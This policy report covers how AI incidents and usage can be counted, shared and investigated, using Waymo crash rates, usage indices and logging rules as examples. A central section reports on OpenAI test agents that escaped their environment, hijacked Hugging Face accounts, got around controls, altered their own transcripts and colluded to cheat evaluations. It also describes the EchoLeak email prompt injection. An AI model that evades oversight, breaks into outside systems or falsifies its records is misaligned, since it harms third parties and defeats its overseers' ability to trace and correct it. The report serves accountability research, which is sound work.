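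Human crash rates are harder to establish than Waymo's. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Location has a larger effect, since human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's San Francisco comparison but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco rate with the human rate in Phoenix would give a reduction of 66% instead of 90%. Waymo therefore weights the human rates by where its own cars drive.

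Crash rates can differ widely depending on whether they count crashes or the vehicles involved. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its vehicles in a crash, so its rate should be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles. Using the rate for crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

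The main dispute is over which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. Its benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. That is reasonable for estimating robotaxis' effect on a city's road safety, but a passenger may want a comparison with a sober professional driver. Waymo says that no public data exist on taxi mileage and that it is hard to estimate how far unimpaired people drive. If such drivers had injury crashes at half the average rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

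Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the results don't show how the cars would perform on a snowy rural road. The results also don't show how safe other companies' cars are. Companies with poor records have little reason to publish their mileage, so relying on voluntary reporting will probably make the industry look safer than it is.

California now requires mileage data on autonomous vehicles, under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) calls for monthly and quarterly reports from 28 April 2026. Members of Congress have proposed two national versions of this requirement. The AV Safety Data Act would require mileage reports, according to the Office of Senator Markey. It would also write NHTSA's existing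 crash reporting into law, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act*.

A draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would require quarterly mileage reports for at least five years, but it would replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order with a requirement to report only serious crashes (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Brooks (2026) told a House committee that the draft would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already does. Researchers would have better mileage data for calculating crash rates but fewer reported crashes to count. If "serious" meant a serious injury or death, they would have about three Waymo crashes to study instead of 182.

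### The incident-to-usage ratio

No other kind of AI has a measure of use as good as miles driven. Trout and colleagues had to combine several indirect measures to arrive at their 80% fall in incidents relative to usage. They set each series to 1 in 2023 where they had data, then averaged the series into two indices:

| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
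| OpenAI's content removals, notices received under EU law and reports of child abuse material | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's banned accounts and reports of child abuse material | Daily ChatGPT messages |
| Lawsuits over generative AI | Tokens processed by several providers |
| | Business spending on access to models, counted twice |

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes and generates. Trout and colleagues counted business spending twice to balance the four measures that mostly reflect consumers. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of the incident index to the usage index was 0.196.

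Trout and colleagues then removed one series at a time. The ratio fell substantially in every case, to between 0.11 (without ChatGPT's users) and 0.31 (without the AI Incident Database) in 2025. When they removed two series at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. In the exception, which left out both the public incidents and the lawsuits, the incident index rose to 145.8 times its starting level. They attribute this rise to missing data for 2023.

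In one of these tests, removing ChatGPT's users raises the usage index from 19.26 to 33.58, or by 74%, which is hard to reconcile with the index's description. In a plain average with business spending counted twice, removing one other series should raise the result by a quarter at most. The discrepancy may come from how the calculation handles series that begin in 2024. Usage clearly grew much faster than public incident reports, but the exact size of the fall in reports relative to usage is less certain.

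The incident rate also depends heavily on which incident count is divided by which measure of use. Public incidents roughly doubled while business spending on models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. But most incidents in the index involve consumers, and business spending doesn't measure consumer use. OpenAI's figures allow a closer match. Between 2024 and 2025, its content moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%.

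Trout and colleagues describe biases in both directions. They suspect that people report a smaller share of AI incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the fall look too large. Token counts also exaggerate the fall, because newer models use many more tokens to reason through a problem and Google now runs AI on every search. Counting banned accounts as incidents makes the fall look too small, because a ban may represent harm that a company prevented. Better detection also leads to more bans even when users behave no worse.

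Removing one or two series at a time cannot correct a bias that affects most of them. The three years of data also provide little information about businesses, which have reputational reasons to hide failures. An insurer could reasonably take the ratio as a sign that claims may grow more slowly than usage, but could not use it to price coverage for a particular customer's agent.

### Users, tasks, tokens or actions

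To price that agent, an insurer needs a unit of use that rises and falls with the chance of a loss. Suppose a company's payment agent has 20 incidents in one year and 60 in the next:

| Unit of use | First year | Second year | Change in incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,500 | Doubles |
| Tasks | 1 million | 3 million | None |
| Tokens | 2 billion | 20 billion | Falls 70% |
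| Payments sent | 10,000 | 60,000 | Falls 50% |

All four changes are correct, but they measure different things. In a count of users, someone who asks one question a month counts the same as someone who runs an agent all day. Tokens measure computing work, so a model that thinks longer about the same payment appears to be used more. Tasks are closer to what a customer cares about, but summarising an email and moving $1 million can each be one task. If most losses come from wrong payments, the number of payments is the best denominator. For an agent that gives medical advice, the number of patients advised would be better.

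*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed unit, consisting of one task for one customer and the sequence of actions the agent took. The method scores each action partly by how much damage it could do and how uncertain it is, then multiplies the result by how hard the action is to reverse. An action that only reads a file scores zero. The customer also matters, because a deletion that does little harm in a test database could be a disaster in a bank's records.

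In a simulated portfolio, this approach cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per episode compared with charging every user of a product the same. The simulation has no real claims to check against, and Xu and colleagues calculate its losses with their own rules, so it probably overstates how well the method works. On 5,000 real coding runs, their score separated failures from successes only modestly better than chance (0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also found that doing less is not always safer, since a customer-service agent can fail by not acting. Still, counting irreversible actions would be practical for agents with narrow jobs, because the software that carries out a payment or deletion can keep the count.

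Insurers need records of many uses to establish that a failure rate is low. If an agent makes *n* payments with no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 100,000 correct payments, the true rate could still be three in 100,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million payments without a failure. Few customers could supply records of that many payments, but a developer or vendor with thousands of customers might.

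### How developers count private conversations

Developers already publish some data on use. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, sorts samples of conversations with its Claude models by the kind of work they resemble. The index reports shares of the sample, which cannot serve as a denominator without the total number of conversations. If software work fell from 40% to 30% of conversations while the total tripled, the number of software conversations would have more than doubled.

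OpenAI has published usage totals for ChatGPT's consumer plans. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, put daily messages at 451 million in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%, so work messages grew about 3.4-fold while all messages grew 5.8-fold. If work-related incidents had also grown 3.4-fold, the number of incidents per work message would have stayed the same, but the number per message of any kind would have fallen by about 42%.

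Developers use language models to sort conversations without having staff read them. In Anthropic's system, Clio, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the rest for private information. Analysts see groups such as "help with tax forms" and the size of each. OpenAI's researchers similarly removed personal details before automated classifiers labelled the messages.

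Mistakes by the classifier can badly distort counts of rare uses. Suppose 1% of conversations involve medical advice, and a classifier finds 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of all the others. It will report a share of 2.88%, almost three times the truth, and the incident rate for medical advice will look almost two-thirds too low. If people have measured the classifier's errors on a labelled sample, they can correct the figure:

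true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is 0.88% divided by 88%, or 1%. Developers would therefore need to publish error rates along with their counts.

### Sharing the counts with insurers and governments

According to CSIS, the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI is that insurers lack information about their customers' AI. Under the data-sharing arrangement Trout and colleagues propose, a model provider could, with the customer's consent, send the insurer monthly usage counts for each model version. The insurer would not need to see any conversations. It could charge a provisional premium and adjust it at the end of the year, as workers' compensation insurers do once they know an employer's actual payroll.

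Governments could copy the vehicle bills and require quarterly usage totals for each widely used model, divided by broad type of use. Developers would have a reason to overstate usage, since a higher total makes their incident rate look lower. The independent verifiers that CSIS wants governments to license could check reported business use against billing records. Free consumer use would be harder to check. One download can lead to ten tasks or ten million, so measuring the use of models that people download and run privately would require surveys or separate reports.

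Usage totals can compromise privacy, because comparing them can reveal what one person did. For example, a developer might report that 50 employees of a company used a mental health chatbot in May and 49 did in June. If only one person left the company in between, a colleague could guess that this person had used the chatbot. Withholding totals for small groups helps, but someone can still subtract one large total from another. Differential privacy gives stronger protection by adding random noise, so that the published figure hardly depends on any one person.

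The amount of noise that differential privacy adds depends on how much one person can change the total. Suppose a developer counts at most 100 conversations per person and uses a fairly strict privacy setting of ε = 0.1. A common method would add noise with a typical size of about 1,400. That would change a total of 1 million conversations by about 0.14%, but it would make a count of 20 incidents meaningless. Differential privacy therefore suits measures of use much better than counts of rare harm, which need other protections, such as restricted access.

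Companies may want to keep usage data secret because a breakdown by product and month would show competitors which products were growing. As with a deployment register, a neutral body could hold the details and publish only delayed, combined totals. But confidentiality needs limits. NHTSA's order lets companies request confidentiality for the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the description of the crash. Consumer Reports argues that details of crashes on public roads should almost never be confidential. Keeping the software version secret would also prevent outsiders from calculating whether an update had made the cars safer.

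Employees may reasonably worry that a system built to count AI use will be used to watch them, and customers may fear that an insurer or the police will ask for more than totals. A law could limit the data's use to pricing, safety research and warnings, set a deadline for deleting detailed records, and require a court order for anything about an individual. In Europe, data protection law does not apply to truly anonymous totals, but a developer still needs a legal basis to read personal conversations to produce them.

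The safest system would collect as little as possible. A provider can count requests, tokens and tool calls without storing any text, even for customers who don't let it keep their conversations. These counts would be enough to adjust a premium or notice that use had tripled. Sorting conversations by purpose requires a model to read them, so developers should sort only samples, and only where the purpose affects the risk.

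## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the search for its source

Usage counts don't show what a model did to anyone other than its users. In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion but could not identify the model or company behind it. OpenAI held the rest of the evidence, but nobody there connected it to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

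### From the intrusion to the acknowledgement

Most of these dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The start date comes from a timeline in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI models are active against Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
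| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to investigate one of its own tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about credentials, and the two find the link |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the first contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave before its report came out. Either way, the companies were in touch for at least three days before they realised OpenAI was the source.

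Hugging Face's log contained 17,000 events, which would take a person about 35 eight-hour days to read at one event a minute. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff had language models read the events instead and rebuilt the timeline in hours. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

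This analysis showed what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched, but not which model it was, because different models can write the same command. Hugging Face said it could have been a commercial model whose user had bypassed its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both possibilities were wrong, since the source was a developer testing its own models with reduced safeguards. A deployment register probably would not have helped either, because the main model was an internal prototype and existing registers do not cover a developer's private tests.

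### How the companies matched their records

When OpenAI began its investigation on 19 July, it saw no connection to Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account at another company. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already revoked two of them while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

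| Record | Who held it | What it could not show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Log of events inside Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Which model or company was acting |
| Credentials revoked after the intrusion | Hugging Face | Who had taken them |
| Files preserved from the outside account | OpenAI | Whether the credentials in them had played a part in the disclosed intrusion |
| Test records and transcripts of the agents' work | OpenAI | What Hugging Face had detected |

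Hugging Face had detected that an attacker took the two revoked credentials. Without that finding, the revocations would have been weak evidence, because Hugging Face had also started replacing other credentials as a precaution. Even so, OpenAI said in its report only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. The server name and the shared account made the case much stronger.

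OpenAI could probably have found the link without Hugging Face's help, because its transcripts included the agents' work against Hugging Face. But its staff had no particular reason to search them for that name until the credentials turned up. There had also been earlier signs of trouble. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Another alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take a compromised internal service offline and preserve its storage, but cyber tests resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

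The match identified the company, but it took longer to establish publicly which models were involved. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The August report attributes most of the intrusion to this prototype. An unnamed source had told Bloomberg that a third model took part. OpenAI's report describes a third model, but in separate activity inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, which may explain the discrepancy.

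The companies' first accounts also disagreed about how the models got into Hugging Face, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later contributed to a fuller account that Hugging Face published on 27 July. HiddenLayer, a security firm, notes that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own logs and from agent logs it recovered elsewhere.

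On 16 July, an insurer would have seen an apparent crime by an unknown attacker, which Hugging Face had reported to law enforcement. By 21 July, the intrusion had been attributed to OpenAI and looked more like an accident at another company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### The request for the full log

Delangue asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces (step-by-step records of their work) and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence (Ticong, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, 27 July 2026). He wanted complete traces and called for "radical transparency" (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026).

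OpenAI's offer in August was more limited. It published its technical report and let three researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine records at its offices. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the visit at six days in total. The reviewers covered about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

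OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. METR (2026) adds that the review excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation process. The reviewers could therefore check OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour but not of its own response. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

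OpenAI had good reason not to publish the complete traces. They would probably include working attack methods, credentials and private data from Hugging Face, which had itself been glad to keep such material on its own machines. But these concerns are a much weaker reason to withhold the traces from Hugging Face or from an investigator who can keep them secure.

Even complete traces would not have been fully reliable. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. If that share applies to all 1,300 transcripts, about 90 contained false or missing steps. The Replit case raised the same problem on a smaller scale. The reviewers also needed AI agents to get through so much material, and these reviewing agents sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes.

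Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI on 4 August to preserve everything it had on the breach. Such a demand protects evidence for a future case but does not make it public.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI in September. Hawley sent 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, and Blumenthal asked about the limits on the outside reviewers, among other things, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

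### What outsiders found from May

The review started with the events of 26 June, so it left out what happened in May. On 16 September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had taken over Hugging Face user accounts and looked for flaws in the site nearly two months before the July intrusion.

凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the finding to an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller. He said that agents had broken into two accounts on 13 May and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers thought the agents might have been looking for a way in, but saw no evidence that they had found one. Neither Wiedermann-Moeller nor OpenAI found a link to the July intrusion.

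An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the August report had already disclosed the events of 13 May and that the company had privately told Hugging Face about the related activity. The reply supports Wiedermann-Moeller's finding that something happened that day, but the public disclosure appears to have been incomplete. The report's main account of 13 May describes one agent using one exposed credential to look for a file, while researchers said the activity went further.

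Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the larger incident if it had noticed this behaviour in May. That is plausible but uncertain. The May agents had permission to use the web and the July agents did not, so blocking the earlier activity would not necessarily have stopped the later activity. But noticing it would have given OpenAI a reason to search its other tests for contact with Hugging Face.

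Outsiders made other discoveries before OpenAI did, or at least before it published them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had traced agent activity to 12 more websites, which they believed came from a separate group of agents. In a case involving the software-sharing site RubyGems, people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's staff learned that their AI was behind malicious activity only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, discovered it. As with Hugging Face, attribution in these cases began with traces on other people's websites.

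### Which laws required a report

None of the AI incident laws in force in July clearly required either company to tell the public. The EU's duty for high-risk systems had not begun, New York's law takes effect in 2027, and the federal cyber reporting rule was unfinished. Data-breach laws could have applied to Hugging Face if the agents had taken people's personal data, but on 16 July the company was still checking whether they had affected customer data.

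The EU's separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models was in force, and GPT-5.6 Sol was released that month. But the main model was an unreleased prototype, and GPT-5.6 Sol was running in an internal test with reduced safeguards. It is unclear whether the duty covers a model in that setting.

California's law is also hard to apply. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out several of its triggers. The agents got around controls and altered records, so the trigger for models that deceive their developer might apply. That trigger excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because this was a test of hacking. The behaviour would still have to materially increase catastrophic risk.

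Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the intrusion as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on government orders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news analysis, lists the events that developers would have to report:

- at least 10 deaths;
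- $100 million in damage;
- sabotage of a shutdown instruction;
- a model hiding its capabilities or actions from monitoring;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

The intrusion might fit either of the last two. But the bill requires a report only if the event happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a structured test. On a plain reading, the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the incident its sponsors cited. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure, so the drafters could not have written the exemption with this case in mind.

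Some exemption is justified because developers deliberately try to make models misbehave in tests, and having to report every time they succeed might discourage testing. That reason no longer applies once a test affects someone who did not agree to take part. A lawyer might argue that the models left the structured test when they left its environment, so the exemption no longer covered them. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exemption whenever a model enters an outside system without permission.

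### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers soon disclosed similar events. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a case of its own, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had as well.

In Anthropic's four cases, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's assessment, published in September, concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had not tried to conceal anything. Anthropic could hardly have reached these conclusions without stored transcripts, because a victim's log contains a model's actions but not its reasoning. The finding about concealment also depends on those transcripts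 being complete, which OpenAI's were not.

A developer can sometimes confirm that its model was responsible without transcripts. OpenAI did so using credentials, a server name and an account, and Meta or Google could have used similar records. Transcripts matter more for explaining why a model acted and for finding intrusions that no victim has noticed. A developer that deletes them early may find fewer incidents to disclose, so Anthropic's four cases don't show that its models enter outside systems more often than its competitors' models do.

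## Which records must exist before an incident

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July 2026 intrusion by comparing records they had made before either knew what to look for. A company can gather some evidence months after an incident, such as its total losses, but it can't recover a prompt that nobody stored.

### What can be rebuilt afterwards

Suppose a company's AI agent pays $80,000 into a criminal's account in early March and an auditor notices in October. The auditor can still get the bank statement, the contract with the agent's vendor and accounts from the staff involved. Other evidence will be missing unless someone saved it at the time:

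| Record | Why the auditor can't rebuild it in October |
|---|---|
| Prompts and other inputs | The software may discard them when the task ends |
| Tool outputs | The web page or database that the agent read may have changed |
| Model version | The product can keep its name when the provider changes the model |
| Settings | Engineers may have replaced the old values |
| Permissions | Staff may have changed the agent's access since March |
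| Amount of use | A bill shows spending or tokens, not how many payments the agent made |

Settings can matter as much as the model. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had modified the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. A record of the model version alone would not have shown the change.

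### Three groups of records

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the evidence into three groups:

| Group | What it includes | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside information, reasoning, actions, timestamps, and logs from filters and other software around the model | What happened, step by step |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, settings, training methods, change logs, and a way to run the model again | Whether the system's design made the failure likely |
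| Information about tools | Each tool's version, powers, access requirements, errors and state | Whether something outside the model contributed |

Ezell and colleagues link these records to three kinds of possible causes. In the payment example, the malicious email is a contextual factor. If the software around the model failed to filter it out, that would be a system factor. If the model treated text in the email as an instruction from its user, they would call that a cognitive error. The term describes a visible mistake and doesn't imply a human-like mind. One incident can have all three causes, and each suggests a different fix.

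In 2025 researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but its public advisories don't explain why Copilot complied. The model may have failed to tell the attacker's instructions from the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To determine which happened and whether the fix is adequate, an investigator would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and a history of changes to Copilot's defences.

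Records about an agent's tools are easy to overlook. An investigator needs to know whether the agent used its owner's login, the developer's login or an account it had created. The investigator also needs to know the state of the tool before and after the incident, such as what was in a shopping cart. Some of this information, such as browser settings and installed software, exists only on the user's computer, so the developer would have to ask for it.

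A model's recorded reasoning sometimes reveals a false assumption or a plan to cheat, but it does not always match the process that produced the action, so investigators should check it against the tool calls and their results.

### Recording the whole trajectory

One question and one answer may be enough to describe a simple chatbot's failure. But in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) argue that a report on an agent has to cover its whole trajectory, the sequence of reasoning, tool calls, memory access and messages that led to the incident. They drew on 23 experts to list what such a record should contain.

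Suppose the payment agent read a fraudulent email in January and saved the criminal's bank details in its memory as the supplier's. In March it looked up the supplier's account and sent a payment to the criminal. The March log would show the agent correctly following its stored records, so investigators would need the January log to find out where the false details came from.

Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want a record of everything the agent reads from and writes to memory, along with the origin of any outside data. They also separate what the design allowed from what happened:

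- the tools the agent could use, and those it did use;
- the freedom it had to act alone, and how much a person supervised it in practice;
- the other agents it could call on, and those it did call on.

The record should also show whose identity the agent used for each action and who delegated the task. If one agent passes work to another, the combination can fail even if each agent behaves as designed, so a log from only one of them could miss the cause.

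Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. It may record only the screen coordinates of a click, but an investigator needs to know that the agent clicked "approve". The clocks on two machines may also be out of sync. If a payment is made one second after a manager approves it, and the payment system's clock is two seconds behind, the logs will show the payment first.

Logs of software events can also miss what the people involved understood. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight. A log might show that a manager approved the $80,000 payment but not whether she could see the account number or had the authority to refuse. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would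 name the reviewer and state what she could decide and when she had to step in.

The case for recording full trajectories is based on expert judgment. Pustozerova and colleagues did not test whether investigators reach better conclusions when they have every item on the list, and they do not settle which items should be compulsory. Still, the January email shows how a record of only the final task can lead investigators to the wrong cause.

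### Who holds the records, and for how long

The evidence is usually split between several companies:

| Question | Record needed | Usual holder | How long it lasts | EU legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | Model version, settings, session identifier | Developer and deployer | Each company decides | Six months for high-risk systems' logs, but generally no required version field |
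| Who was responsible? | Permissions, delegation, approvals | Deployer | Until someone overwrites them, unless the deployer keeps a history | Same log rule, but no required field for delegation |
| What caused the harm? | Full trajectory | Developer, deployer and tool suppliers | 30 days by default at Anthropic in 2025; not stored under zero-retention agreements | Same log rule, for logs under the company's control |
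| Who else was exposed? | Customers by version, and amount of use | Developer and vendors | As long as billing records, which may omit the version | No field for the underlying model in the EU database |

The 30-day figure comes from Ezell and colleagues, who also report that Anthropic could keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation, or longer if the law required it. In the payment example, a 30-day log of the March task would be gone by early April.

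Few developers say publicly how they would trace problems beyond their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI companies and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered "downstream attribution". Other companies may do this without publishing it.

The EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Article 12, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the same minimum for deployers. The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed all three duties, along with the other high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August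 2028, depending on the type of system. The exemption for systems already on sale also covers these duties.

The rule also has gaps. It applies only to logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Under the Act, the period must suit the system's purpose, so some companies may have to keep logs for longer than six months, but they must work out how long themselves. The Act sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and who checked the result, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

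Keeping logs for six months would not be long enough in the payment example, even if the rule applied. The company could delete the January log in July and the March log in September, before the auditor noticed anything in October. Pustozerova and colleagues make the same point about attacks that build up gradually.

Officials can sometimes extend the retention period. The amendment lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep the data the office needs to check compliance. Such an order cannot recover logs that have already been deleted.

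### Counting losses by version

Records can also reveal a pattern that no single incident would. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same AI product. Some have moved to a new model version, and an insurer counts the firms that suffer a loss during the year:

| | Firms | Firms with a loss | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 400 | 36 | 9% |
| Old version | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% |

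If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 1% of the firms on the new version would have had a loss anyway. That is four firms, so about 32 of the 36 losses are attributable to the new version:

attributable losses = 400 × (9% − 1%) = 32

Without version records, the insurer would know only that there were 42 losses among 1,000 firms. It might raise everyone's premium when it would be better to warn 400 firms.

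The estimate is uncertain because the old version's rate depends on only six losses. A 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.4% to 2.2%, which would put the attributable losses between about 27 and 35.

Inaccurate records would hide part of the difference. If a quarter of the firms in each group were recorded under the wrong version, the apparent rates would be about 6.3% and 2.5%, and only about 17 losses would seem attributable to the new version, roughly half the true number.

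A more serious problem is confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in some other way that affects their losses. Suppose the firms that updated first were mostly those whose agents can make payments:

| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that can make payments | 36 losses in 360 firms (10%) | 6 losses in 60 firms (10%) |
| Agents that cannot | 0 losses in 40 firms | 0 losses in 540 firms |

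The totals are the same as before, but the new version now makes no difference to the loss rate. Firms with payment agents have a 10% loss rate on either version, and the others have no losses, so the number of losses attributable to the new version falls from 32 to zero. The insurer could discover this only if someone had recorded each agent's permissions.

Differences in the amount of use can mislead in the same way. If firms on the new version ran nine times as many tasks each, the two versions would have the same loss rate per task. An insurer can account for known differences by comparing similar firms, or each firm before and after it updated. A developer can do better by randomly choosing which customers receive a new version first, since the groups should then be alike even in ways nobody recorded.

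### From a group's rate to a single claim

Even a fair comparison does not show which firms lost money because of the new version. If 32 of the 36 losses are attributable to it, each firm could say there is about an 89% chance that the new version caused its loss. The new version did not cause about four of the losses, but the rates don't show which.

Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. If a court relied on the group rates alone, all 36 firms could win, including the four that would have had a loss anyway. If the new version had instead caused three of seven losses, each firm's claim would have a 43% chance of being true, so all seven would lose, including the three with valid claims.

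The figure of 32 is also a net effect, because the new version may have prevented some losses while causing others. At the extreme, it could have caused all 36 losses and prevented all four that the old version would have caused.

An activity log can help establish the cause of a particular loss, which the rates cannot. One firm's log might show that the agent followed instructions hidden in an invoice, and another's that an employee typed the wrong account number. The quality of the evidence could also affect insurance terms. Xu and colleagues suggest that insurers could cover well-documented actions, such as a change to a database, on ordinary terms. For losses that are harder to verify, the customer might have to bear part of the cost and accept a lower limit.

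### Why replaying an incident may fail

An investigator with a good log may want to rerun the task to see whether the agent repeats the mistake. Trout and colleagues suggest that a claims adjuster could send the same prompts to the underlying model without the deployer's added software. If the model still fails, the developer is more likely to be at fault.

Developers retire old versions of their models, so the version involved in an incident may no longer be available to investigators, and testing a newer one would tell them little about the failure. Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access, either at the company's offices or through a special connection, but this is only possible if the developer has kept the model.

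Model outputs are also partly random. If an agent makes a certain mistake in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 replays will never reproduce it. Exact repeats are even less likely on long tasks. If an agent has a 99% chance of repeating its original choice at each step, it has only about a 60% chance of repeating all the choices in a 50-step task. Investigators can reduce this variation if they have a record of the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. Small differences in hardware can still change the result.

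Outside content that the victim doesn't control can change too. For example, a web page with hidden instructions may disappear, as Trout and colleagues note. If the log includes the page's full text, the investigator can feed it back to the agent. This is also safer than replaying the incident with live tools, which could send the criminal another $80,000. But if the agent takes a different action during the replay, the log won't contain the tool's response to it.

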